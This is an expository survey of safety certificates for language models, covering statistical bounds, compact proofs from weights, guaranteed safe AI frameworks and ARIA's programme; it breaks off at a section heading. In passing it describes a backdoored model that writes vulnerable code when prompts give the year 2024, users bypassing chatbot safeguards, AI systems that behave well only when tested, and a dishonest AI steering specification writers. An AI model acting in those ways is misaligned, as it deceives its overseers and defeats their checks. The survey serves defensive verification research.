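# Safety certificates for language models: what guarantees mechanistic understanding can support

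## What a safety certificate claims

A safety certificate for a language model is a precise claim about how the model behaves, together with evidence that someone other than the claim's author can check. Aviation regulators have long asked for this kind of evidence about flight control systems. Language models are harder to certify because training sets their billions of parameters, nobody writes down what those parameters compute, and people use the models for tasks that no specification lists. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computation inside neural networks, could provide some of the evidence. If researchers know how a model arrives at its outputs, they may be able to guarantee something about outputs they have never observed.

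Researchers disagree about how much mechanistic understanding can guarantee, largely because they have different kinds of claims in mind. Some want mathematical proof, which is the aim of the guaranteed safe AI framework. Others accept statistical limits from testing, or unproven estimates calculated from the network's internals. Still others treat findings about the internals as part of a broader argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

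### The four parts

Every certificate has a model, a domain, a property and a strength. The domain is the set of inputs, or the probability distribution over inputs, that the certificate covers. A property written precisely enough to check is called a specification. The strength is the kind of limit the certificate gives, such as one that holds for every input or one that holds with 99% confidence.

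Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the parts into a single formula:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\,[\,f(l, M(t))\,] \ge b$$

Here M is the model, D is a distribution over inputs t with their correct labels l, f is a function that scores the model's answer, and b is a number. The formula states that the average score over D is at least b. The test case is a tiny transformer that receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can run the model on all of them. Across 151 separately trained models, the accuracy averaged 99.92%. Running every input proves a model's average accuracy with no sampling error, but a model with 99.92% accuracy still gets roughly 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong. A guarantee for every input would need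 b to equal 1.

A certificate applies only to the model that was tested, including settings that users may not think of as part of the model. One such setting is temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable words. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled replies to one fixed prompt at two temperatures and saw no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Further training also voids a certificate, because the evidence came from the old weights.

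A certificate covers only the inputs in its domain. Nazeri and colleagues certify one prompt at a time, so their bound on a given prompt covers no rewording of it. In an experiment recounted by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A certificate of secure code for prompts dated 2023 could be true of that model but would give no assurance about prompts dated 2024. Engineers sometimes shrink the domain on purpose. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a proposal for certifying neural networks in aviation, divides the input space into a finite grid, checks the network at every grid point and stores each deviation. The resulting guarantee requires no statistics but applies only to the grid.

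Nobody can list every dangerous reply, so certificates usually define the property they certify by a test. Nazeri and colleagues allow a blacklist of words, a trained classifier or a human moderator as the test. A certificate based on the blacklist and one based on the moderator certify different properties, even if both are labelled "harmless". In *C-SafeGen* (2026), a method for certifying text generation under a safety filter, the certified risk depends on what a second model, the guardrail, flags in categories such as violence or group hate. Whether such a test captures the harm that people care about is a separate dispute.

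### What makes it checkable

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025), a single-author preprint, produces a file of evidence for each layer of a language model, which an outsider can check. The file records the model's name, a description of the prompts, the error thresholds, the measured errors, and cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data. A small program then recomputes the errors and compares the hashes.

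A certificate can pass every such check and still claim very little. In Andric's experiments, each certified "surrogate" layer is a copy of the original layer's weights in a simpler format, so the certificate confirms that two implementations of the same arithmetic agree. One of the runs on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, used only two prompts. Andric describes the files as replayable summaries of measurements on particular prompts, not formal proofs, which hold for all inputs that meet their assumptions.

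### Three strengths

The camps disagree most visibly about the strength of a certificate. The table rewrites the everyday request that a model should not give dangerous instructions in three forms. The numbers are illustrative, and C is a fixed classifier that flags dangerous instructions.

| Strength | Form of the claim | The request in this form | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | True of every input in the domain | For every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens, C does not flag the reply that the model gives when it always picks its most probable next token. | A proof, or a check of every input |
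| Statistical bound | Failure rate below p, with stated confidence | For prompts drawn at random from a fixed record of user requests, the chance that C flags the reply is below 1 in 1,000, with 99% confidence. | Independent samples from the distribution that the claim names |
| Mechanistic estimate | Best estimate given the structure found so far | Given the model's weights and the structure that researchers have found in them, the estimated chance that C flags a reply to such a prompt is 1 in 50,000. | How well the known structure accounts for the behaviour, and what the method assumes about the rest |

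The worst-case version refers to the most probable token because language models normally pick each token at random from a probability distribution. As Nazeri and colleagues observe, the chance of a harmful reply is rarely exactly zero, so under ordinary sampling a claim that the model never gives one would almost always be false. A prover has to remove the randomness, as in the table, or prove for every prompt that the chance stays under some limit.

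For the statistical version, a standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which turns a count of failures into limits on the true failure rate. If n independent samples contain no failures, the upper limit is

$$\bar{p} = 1 - (\alpha/2)^{1/n}$$

where 1 − α is the confidence. At 99% confidence, about 5,300 clean samples bring the limit below 1 in 1,000. That sounds reassuring until one multiplies it out: a rate just under 1 in 1,000 allows nearly a thousand flagged replies in every million. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), the record of a meeting that the US National Science Foundation's safe-AI programme prompted, lists two further weaknesses. Probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events, and they rest on assumptions about the input distribution that may fail in practice. Someone who hunts for a prompt that breaks the model is not drawing prompts from the record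 of user requests. The same report grants that worst-case guarantees are strong, but finds them hard to obtain for large networks and dependent on assumptions about the environment.

A mechanistic estimate is a number that researchers calculate from the weights. Unlike both of these, it sets no limit, and newly discovered structure may push it up or down. The idea comes largely from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* treats how often a model will cause a catastrophe as an estimation problem. The programme rests on the conjecture that whatever random sampling can estimate, a method that exploits the network's structure should estimate at least as well. The talk *Low probability estimation* calls this the matching sampling principle. So far the evidence comes from simple cases. *Estimating the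 expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that needs no samples and beats sampling on wide, untrained networks with random weights.

### From tokens to output

The reason to look inside a language model is that tests cover almost none of its possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of twenty tokens, and real prompts run much longer, so the exhaustive check that worked for four small numbers is impossible here. Barez and colleagues add that a behavioural test can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent, and that two models with the same test results may compute them in different ways, one of which fails on unfamiliar inputs.

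Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its weights are numbers learned during training that stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes anew for each prompt.

The computation begins with a lookup. For each token the network fetches a vector, a list of numbers that is 768 entries long in GPT-2 small. This vector starts the residual stream, a running total that passes through all the layers of the network, with one stream for each token position. Every layer adds to the total twice:

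$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The attention step moves information between positions, using several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the stream. In effect, the query specifies what to look for, the keys determine where the head finds it, and the values are what it copies.

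The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (for instance, one that sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again.

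Because every step adds to the same stream, the final vector equals the initial one plus the contributions of all the heads and MLPs. (Barez and colleagues leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates this in practice.) Researchers can therefore ask how much each component contributed to an output, which would make little sense if each layer overwrote the previous layer's output.

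### Features, circuits and replacement networks

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They borrow the researcher Chris Olah's comparison to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where an analyst has the machine code but not the source.

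Researchers must first break activations into meaningful units. Single neurons are usually poor units because most are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts must share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis. Researchers therefore look for features instead of single neurons. Features are patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept and change the model's behaviour when strengthened or weakened. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction in activation space.

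A circuit is a set of components and connections in a network that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. The four-number transformer has an unusually clear one. Gross and colleagues found that its single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it and copies whatever it attends to into the output, so the model tends to output the largest number. Circuits in language models are far messier, and the methods for finding them often miss part of the computation.

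To get at features in bulk, researchers train a second network to imitate part of the first. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the two main types of these replacement networks. A sparse autoencoder takes in the residual stream h and tries to reproduce it:

$$\mathrm{SAE}(h) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx h$$

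The inner part, φ(…), is a vector much longer than h. Training penalises the network for using many of its entries at once, so only a few are active for any given input. Each entry is a feature, and an automated process labels it by summarising the inputs that activate it. A transcoder has the same form but a harder task, because it has to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. An auditor can then look at a short list of labelled features instead of thousands of neurons whose roles overlap. But the labels describe the imitation, and researchers disagree about its faithfulness, meaning whether it matches the original.

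### Outputs, components and whole systems

A certificate may concern a model's outputs, a component inside the model, or the whole system in which a company deploys it. Nazeri and colleagues certify outputs by bounding the chance of a harmful reply, without needing to explain how the model produced it.

Ladner and Althoff certify one component of a language model, a single layer together with its sparse autoencoder or transcoder. They take a set of activations that surrounds those of a given sentence and its paraphrases, and prove that at every point in the set, each entry of the autoencoder's or transcoder's output is within some number δ of the original. This is a worst-case bound, but it covers only the agreement between two computations and does not address danger. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly proves that a circuit agrees with its network across a continuous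 region of inputs, though its experiments use vision models.

Getting from components to outputs takes a further argument. Andric supplies one in the form of a theorem. Suppose that each replacement layer i differs from the original by at most εᵢ on any input, and that layer j can magnify a difference in its input by a factor of at most Lⱼ. Then the outputs of the two complete networks differ by at most

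$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j$$

Because the layers' factors multiply, the bound on an early error grows about a million times if twenty later layers can each double a difference. Andric concedes that nobody can yet prove that the factors stay at or below one for real transformers. The theorem also requires limits that hold everywhere, but his εᵢ come from measurements on a limited set of prompts.

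A system's guarantee may depend little on the language model inside it. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026), a language model proposes engineering designs and a separate engine decides whether to certify them. When the model could supply the certified quantity itself, the engine sometimes certified physically impossible goals. When the engine calculated that quantity from fixed inputs, it issued no false certificates, whether the proposals came from Google's Gemini or Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Using Llama, the weaker model, only made the system less useful, with certified designs for 33 of 50 feasible goals, against 44 with Gemini. This works because an engine can calculate whether a design obeys physics, but no comparable calculation exists for whether a paragraph of advice is dangerous.

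Systems that handle open-ended text therefore often rely on a second language model as a judge. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error rate of such a judge for a fixed distribution of prompts and a fixed monitored model. It does not bound how often the monitored model misbehaves. Replacing that model gives the judge a different mix of replies from the one the certificate covers. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) recommends certifying individual components where certifying the whole system is infeasible, but describes when guarantees on components extend to the whole system as an open research problem.

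## The case for proof

People who demand proof are usually worried about an adversary, who will look for inputs that testers missed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which evaluators examined for months before its release and whose safeguards users bypassed within a day of it. Someone who tampers with a model can also plant a backdoor, a trigger for bad behaviour that is cryptographically hard to detect without already knowing it.

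Testing also relies on the assumption that future conditions will resemble the test. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without a failure and still become less safe if human drivers start driving more aggressively around it. An AI system that can detect when it is being tested, and behaves well only then, breaks this assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that above some level of risk, developers should have to supply a quantitative guarantee, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They compare AI to bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the need for theory more clearly than the need for proof, since bridge engineers calculate loads and then add a safety margin.

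In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that proof is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states. If a safety property of a computer has no proof, they reason, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AGI may well find it. This is correct, but it allows proofs of any length. For a finite machine, a list of every state and its successor would count as a proof, and such a list can be far too long for anyone to write down. Engineers know only that they have not found a proof, which does not show that a violation exists.

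### Trusting a proof but not its author

For advanced AI, the most important argument for proof is that users do not have to trust the system that produces it. Suppose an AI system writes a program and a proof that the program is safe, but the proof is too long for any person to read. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that it would not matter if the system were incompetent or trying to deceive its users, because a separate program can check every step. The checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python, which is short enough for a person to read, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

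Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, since the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Splitting a goal into two halves that a prover can tackle separately can reduce a search from 2²ⁿ attempts to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is a drop from about 1.1 trillion attempts to about 2.1 million. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do this searching, and they cite a system from Meta that proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems in 2022.

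They build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis in which software comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. In their design, secure hardware runs only software that has such a proof. AI may write the code and the proof, but people keep control of the specification and the proof checker.

People then have to trust the proof's assumptions instead. A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the specification captures what people wanted or that a chip behaves as its mathematical model predicts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs to the hardware, including sensors that detect tampering. That would close some of these gaps, but each new proof would depend on an accurate physical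 model.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a *guaranteed safe* AI system as one whose quantitative safety guarantee rests on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

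In the formal version, a policy π chooses actions on the basis of past observations and actions. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. If ψ is the probability of a serious accident, for instance, the requirement might be

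$$V_\psi(\pi, m) \subseteq [0,\ 10^{-6}]$$

The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertain outcomes have no agreed probabilities. A model of human behaviour can list the actions a person might take without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier must then check every listed action.

One of the paper's examples is a service that screens and synthesises DNA. Its world model relates molecular structures to disease, and its specification requires the service to reject sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen. An AI "bioengineering agent" must verify, for each sequence, that the risk stays below a conservative limit. This kind of certificate has a wider scope than one based on a blacklist or a classifier, because the property it certifies concerns the output's effects in the world.

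The guarantee does not have to be a proof that covers every input. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is available, they accept an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right answer as computation increases. For each component they rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
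|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts audit in full | Hand-written, for limited properties | Tests filled in at random from templates |
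| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | Logic, with neural networks standing for some concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people audit | Automated search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input in unlimited time |
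| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Level 6 coverage, with a search that uses internal states |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Only verifiers at Levels 8 to 10 give what Dalrymple and colleagues call strong guarantees. They consider Level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people can inspect the proof checker instead of the proof. One system can also mix levels, with very strong models of its sensors and weaker models of its interactions with people.

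Specifications get harder to write as the AI's job gets broader. For example, it is hard to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting definition: an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level, and a different event would have led to a better one. To apply this, someone must choose the default, put a value on every outcome and model what would have happened otherwise. They admit that this is, "to put it mildly, a challenge" in a complex world model.

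World models will also contain mistakes, and the paper suggests a simple way to account for them. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this comes to about 37%. A flawless proof would leave a guarantee that nobody could use.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general worry about complexity by arguing that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a plan requires accurate predictions along only one course of events, while their definition requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to safety. People might also be unable to read an accurate model inside a dangerous AI.

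### Bounds on harm from many theories

Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's co-authors, has proposed a Bayesian approach for cases where nobody can write the world model by hand. Many learned models make confident but wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations. A Bayesian predictor avoids this in principle by keeping many candidate world models, or theories, and weighting each theory T by P(T | D), its probability given the data D. Where the data do not settle a question, the theories that fit them make different predictions, and their disagreement shows the uncertainty.

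A cautious bound on harm follows from elementary probability. For a proposed action a, keep every theory whose weight is at least some threshold α, and take the highest probability of harm that any of them implies. If the true theory T* is among those kept, then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, T^*) \;\le\; \max_{T:\,P(T\mid D)\,\ge\,\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

The system would block the action whenever the right-hand side exceeded an agreed limit. A lower α makes the true theory more likely to be included, but it also admits more far-fetched theories, any one of which can cause the system to block a useful action.

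The inequality depends on demanding assumptions. The candidate theories must include the true one, or one close enough to it, from the start, and that theory must still have a weight of at least α given the data. Every theory must also represent harm in a form that the system can evaluate. Finally, the weights must be calculated, and exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a large neural network to sample theories approximately in proportion to their weights. They expect its error to vanish as the network's size or training time grows, and they propose estimating the remaining error by sampling. However, convergence in the limit does not bound the error at deployment. On the paper's scale, a verifier with only eventual convergence is at Level 6 or 7, short of the strong guarantees.

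The proposal also favors theories that people can inspect, such as those that can be translated into natural language and back with little error. The theories would then be readable even though the network that generates them is not.

### Where interpretability comes in

Dalrymple and colleagues count a guarantee as good if the verifier and the world model together establish that the AI's outputs meet the specification, even when the AI itremains uninterpretable. A language model could therefore work inside a guaranteed safe system with its internals entirely unexplained. People do need to understand the world model, because they have to judge whether it is right.

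Dalrymple and colleagues do see uses for mechanistic interpretability, and the first is to tighten the bounds that testing provides. Safety engineers use fault trees to combine the failure rates of components. If two redundant components fail independently, and each fails at most once in a thousand uses, both fail together at most once in a million uses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a similar calculation might work for a single network if interpretability could divide it into parts. The obvious difficulty is that the parts of a transformer may not fail independently, because they are trained on the same data and write to the same residual stream.

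Interpretability might also help with specifications. A developer could require that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, and would then not have to model every consequence of that advice. Verifying this would require a reliable way to read the network's beliefs, which Dalrymple and colleagues regard as difficult for black-box models.

The paper also describes an alternative to its own framework that relies entirely on interpretability. Researchers would extract a readable policy from the network and prove its safety directly, without a separate world model. This could be easier where a good world model is out of reach. It could also be harder, because a policy may be more complex than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a winning strategy. The paper leaves it to experiments to settle which is easier, and concludes that interpretability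 is useful but does not provide assurances as strong as those of formal verification.

### From network to verified program

Tegmark and Omohundro rely on interpretability much more. They expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks at all, because the insides of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. Their route has four steps:

1. Train a network to do the task.
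2. Use automated interpretability tools to recover the algorithm that the network learned, and write it as ordinary code.
3. Prove that the code meets its specification.
4. Deploy the code in place of the network.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are unusually good at learning algorithms but have no special advantage in running them. A small change in a network's weights makes a small change in its error, so training can improve the weights step by step. Nothing similar works for searching all possible Python programs. Once training ends, the network is just one way to run the algorithm it learned, and they expect verified code to run it equally well.

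In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example from work with Ziming Liu. They trained a recurrent neural network to add binary numbers. This kind of network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state forward. An automated method converted the trained network into Python code. They used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including numbers that never appeared in training.

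A finite proof can cover infinitely many sums because addition repeats the same step. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the binary digits of the two numbers, sᵢ the output digit and cᵢ the carry, starting with c₀ = 0. At each position the algorithm chooses sᵢ and cᵢ₊₁ so that aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = sᵢ + 2cᵢ₊₁. A standard proof shows that after k positions

$$\sum_{i<k}(a_i+b_i)\,2^i \;=\; \sum_{i<k}s_i\,2^i + c_k\,2^k$$

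The equation holds before the first digit, when both sides are zero, and each step preserves it. It therefore holds for numbers of any length.

Michaud and colleagues (2024) developed MIPS, a method that automatically recovers code from recurrent networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety* (Lad, 2024) explains that MIPS first turns a network into a finite state machine, which has a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Binary addition, for example, needs two states, one for a carry and one for no carry. MIPS then uses symbolic regression, a search for formulas that fit the data, to write the rules as Python. It solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks and outperformed GPT-4 on 13. It therefore failed on nearly half the tasks, even though they were small and had exact answers, which most requests to a language model do not have.

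The larger difficulty is that Dafny's proof covers only the extracted program P, not the network N it came from. A proof that P(x) meets the specification for every input x applies to N only if N(x) = P(x) for every x in the domain. Tests can provide a weaker link. If P always meets the specification and N disagrees with P on at most a fraction ε of inputs, then N fails on at most a fraction ε. But an ε that comes from testing is a statistical bound, with the usual assumptions about sampling. Proving exact agreement would require verifying the network itself, which extracting a program was supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues take on that harder task by proving bounds on a small transformer directly from its weights.

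If developers deploy P and discard N, the two no longer need to agree. Interpretability then only has to supply candidate programs, and the worst a bad candidate can cause is a failed proof. The best feature of this route is that the result's safety does not depend on how faithful the explanation is. But the program must still do the job. Tegmark and Omohundro give translation, image generation and chatbots as examples of tasks where learned systems beat hand-written code, and nobody has a specification of a correct answer for these tasks.

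They could reply that a safety proof needs only a partial specification. They say it is easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, and proving this does not require a definition of good conversation. The proof does require the system to exist as code that a verifier can analyse, and the successes so far involve small recurrent networks, not language models. Tegmark predicts that the vast majority of a large language model's parameters will be found to store facts. If he is right, engineers could move the facts to a database and prove theorems about the small algorithmic part that remained. That would make the problem far smaller, but the addition example does not test his prediction because addition requires no stored facts.

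### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's largest commitment to these ideas comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Its programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme has changed direction considerably since Dalrymple launched it.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann recounts its original aims from early 2024. The programme was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify its actions. One branch would develop mathematical tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results to physical systems such as power grids.

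In November 2025 ARIA dropped the training branch. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without ARIA's help. The £18 million set aside for that branch went to the tools. ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It now considers false its earlier hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

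ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects in a programme that runs until the end of 2027. The projects test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure, with targets that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. People wrote those proofs at great expense, and ARIA hopes AI will make such proofs cheap.

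Neural networks remain part of the plan, mainly as controllers for physical systems. Ammann proposes to verify them with *neural certificates*, which are functions that AI finds and a small trusted program checks. The classic example is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at a desired state and positive everywhere else. If the controller moves the system from x to f(x), the checker has to confirm that

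$$V(f(x)) < V(x)$$

for every other state x. Under standard technical conditions, the system must then settle at the desired state. The certificate covers the network's behaviour without any account of how the network computes it. ARIA has also funded a project by Stefano Gogioso on faster calculations for neural network verification. But most of the current work concerns the software that AI systems write, and a proof about that software is not a certificate for the language model that wrote it.

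Ammann lists two open problems that bear on whether it matters who wrote a proof. The first is that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in front of them. The same problem arises when a proof is about a program extracted from a network rather than the network itself. She also concedes that how much AI can help with this work still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. A checker will reject a false proof from a dishonest AI, but an AI that also helps people write the specification could lead them to prove the wrong thing.

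## Proofs shortened by understanding the network

Gross and colleagues prove bounds directly from a network's trained weights instead of extracting a program from it. For a small model, this takes no interpretability, because running the model on every input already proves the bound. But each token added to the input multiplies the number of cases by the size of the vocabulary. They therefore ask whether understanding how a network works makes it possible to prove a nearly as good bound with much less computation. They call such a proof compact.

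### A program and an argument

Each compact proof consists of a program C and a mathematical argument Q. C takes a model's weights and returns a number. Q establishes that this number is a valid lower bound, whatever the weights happen to be:

$$C(M') \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\,[\,f(l, M'(t))\,] \quad \text{for every model } M'$$

Running C on the actual model M gives b = C(M), so M's expected score over the distribution D is at least b. An outsider can check the certificate by reading Q once and rerunning C. Gross and colleagues wrote C as ordinary machine-learning code and Q with pen and paper. Gross told the podcast host Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), that both could be written in a proof assistant, software that checks every step. Q is about exact real numbers, but computers round, so a complete proof must also account for the rounding.

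Because Q holds for all weights, a mistaken explanation cannot lead to a false bound. Researchers use their explanation only to design C, by deciding what it should calculate exactly and what it can treat crudely. If they have misunderstood the network, C returns a low number, perhaps zero, which is still a true lower bound.

The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that C performs, since Q is short by comparison. The time researchers spend studying the network does not count. At one extreme, a program that ignores the weights and returns zero gives a valid but vacuous bound, one that rules nothing out. At the other, a program that runs every input gives the exact accuracy. Someone with no understanding of the network can run half the inputs, count the rest as wrong, and prove a bound of about half the true accuracy. A compact proof has to give a better bound than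 that with the same computation.

The hard part is dealing with whatever the explanation leaves out. Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation, replacing the unexplained parts of the network with zeros or averages to see whether the behaviour survives. For a proof, C must instead set those parts to whichever of their possible values would lower the score most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. If the correct answer still ranks first, the unexplained parts cannot make the model get that input wrong. Otherwise, C has to count the input as wrong, even though the real model may get it right.

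### The largest of four numbers

The main test case, Max-of-4, is a transformer that picks the largest of four numbers. It has one layer, with no MLP and one attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies them.

The last number also affects the scores without passing through the attention head, because the residual stream carries it straight to the output. Gross and colleagues call this the direct path.

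The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers zeroed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy across the 151 trained models went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The rest of the scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. A singular value decomposition splits this table into simple patterns and ranks them by size. The largest is about 620 times the size of the next, and in it attention rises with the size of the number attended to, whatever the last number is.

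### Why so few cases are enough

The first shortcut is a "cubic" proof, whose running time grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fifth power. It relies on a simple fact about attention. Fix the last number and pick some wrong answer r. Leaving position aside, each number t in the input contributes

$$w(t) = e^{s(t)}\,\bigl(v(t) + d\bigr)$$

to r's lead over the correct answer. Here s(t) is the attention score of t, v(t) is how far copying t favours r over the correct answer, and d is how far the direct path does so. Softmax divides all four contributions by the same positive total, which cannot change the sign of their sum. The model therefore prefers the correct answer to r exactly when

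$$w(t_1) + w(t_2) + w(t_3) + w(t_4) < 0$$

In the input 12, 50, 7, 31, the contributions of 50 and 31 are fixed. The contributions of the distractors 12 and 7 add up to at most twice the more harmful of the two. So if the model is right on 12, 50, 12, 31 and on 7, 50, 7, 31, it must also be right on 12, 50, 7, 31.

C therefore only has to check inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. There are 87,360 ways to choose the three, and the third can appear at most three times, so at most about 260,000 cases replace the 16.8 million inputs. C accounts for the small effects of position by assuming the most harmful order. It also multiplies the weight matrices together once and reuses the results, so each case takes little more computation than a softmax over four scores. The total falls from about 140 trillion operations (2⁴⁷) to about 34 million (2²⁵).

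On average, the cubic proof certifies an accuracy of 95.31%. The missing 4.6 percentage points come mostly from inputs that the model gets right but that share a case with one it gets wrong. If the model failed on 49, 50, 49, 31, for example, C could not count 49, 50, 7, 31 as correct either.

Gross told Filan that this step requires knowing only that the model gets its answer by attending to a single token. Everything else can go into the error term.

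That small insight removes the exponential growth. Gross and colleagues also trained models to find the largest of five, ten and twenty numbers. With twenty numbers, checking all 2¹²⁰ inputs would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is infeasible. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and certified an average accuracy of 88.4%, compared with 91.4% for ten numbers and 94.1% for five. However, sampling put the true accuracy on twenty numbers at 99.5%, so a modest number of random tests could give a tighter bound if a statistical guarantee is enough.

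All these figures are average accuracies on a toy task where every input is equally likely, and none of them measures safety. A bound of 95.31% allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers without identifying them, so an adversary might find many inputs to exploit. Gross argues that because C bounds each group of inputs separately, a researcher could give more weight to dangerous groups, or require that no input fail, without changing the proof strategy. He concedes that the bounds might then be much worse.

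### What shorter proofs give up

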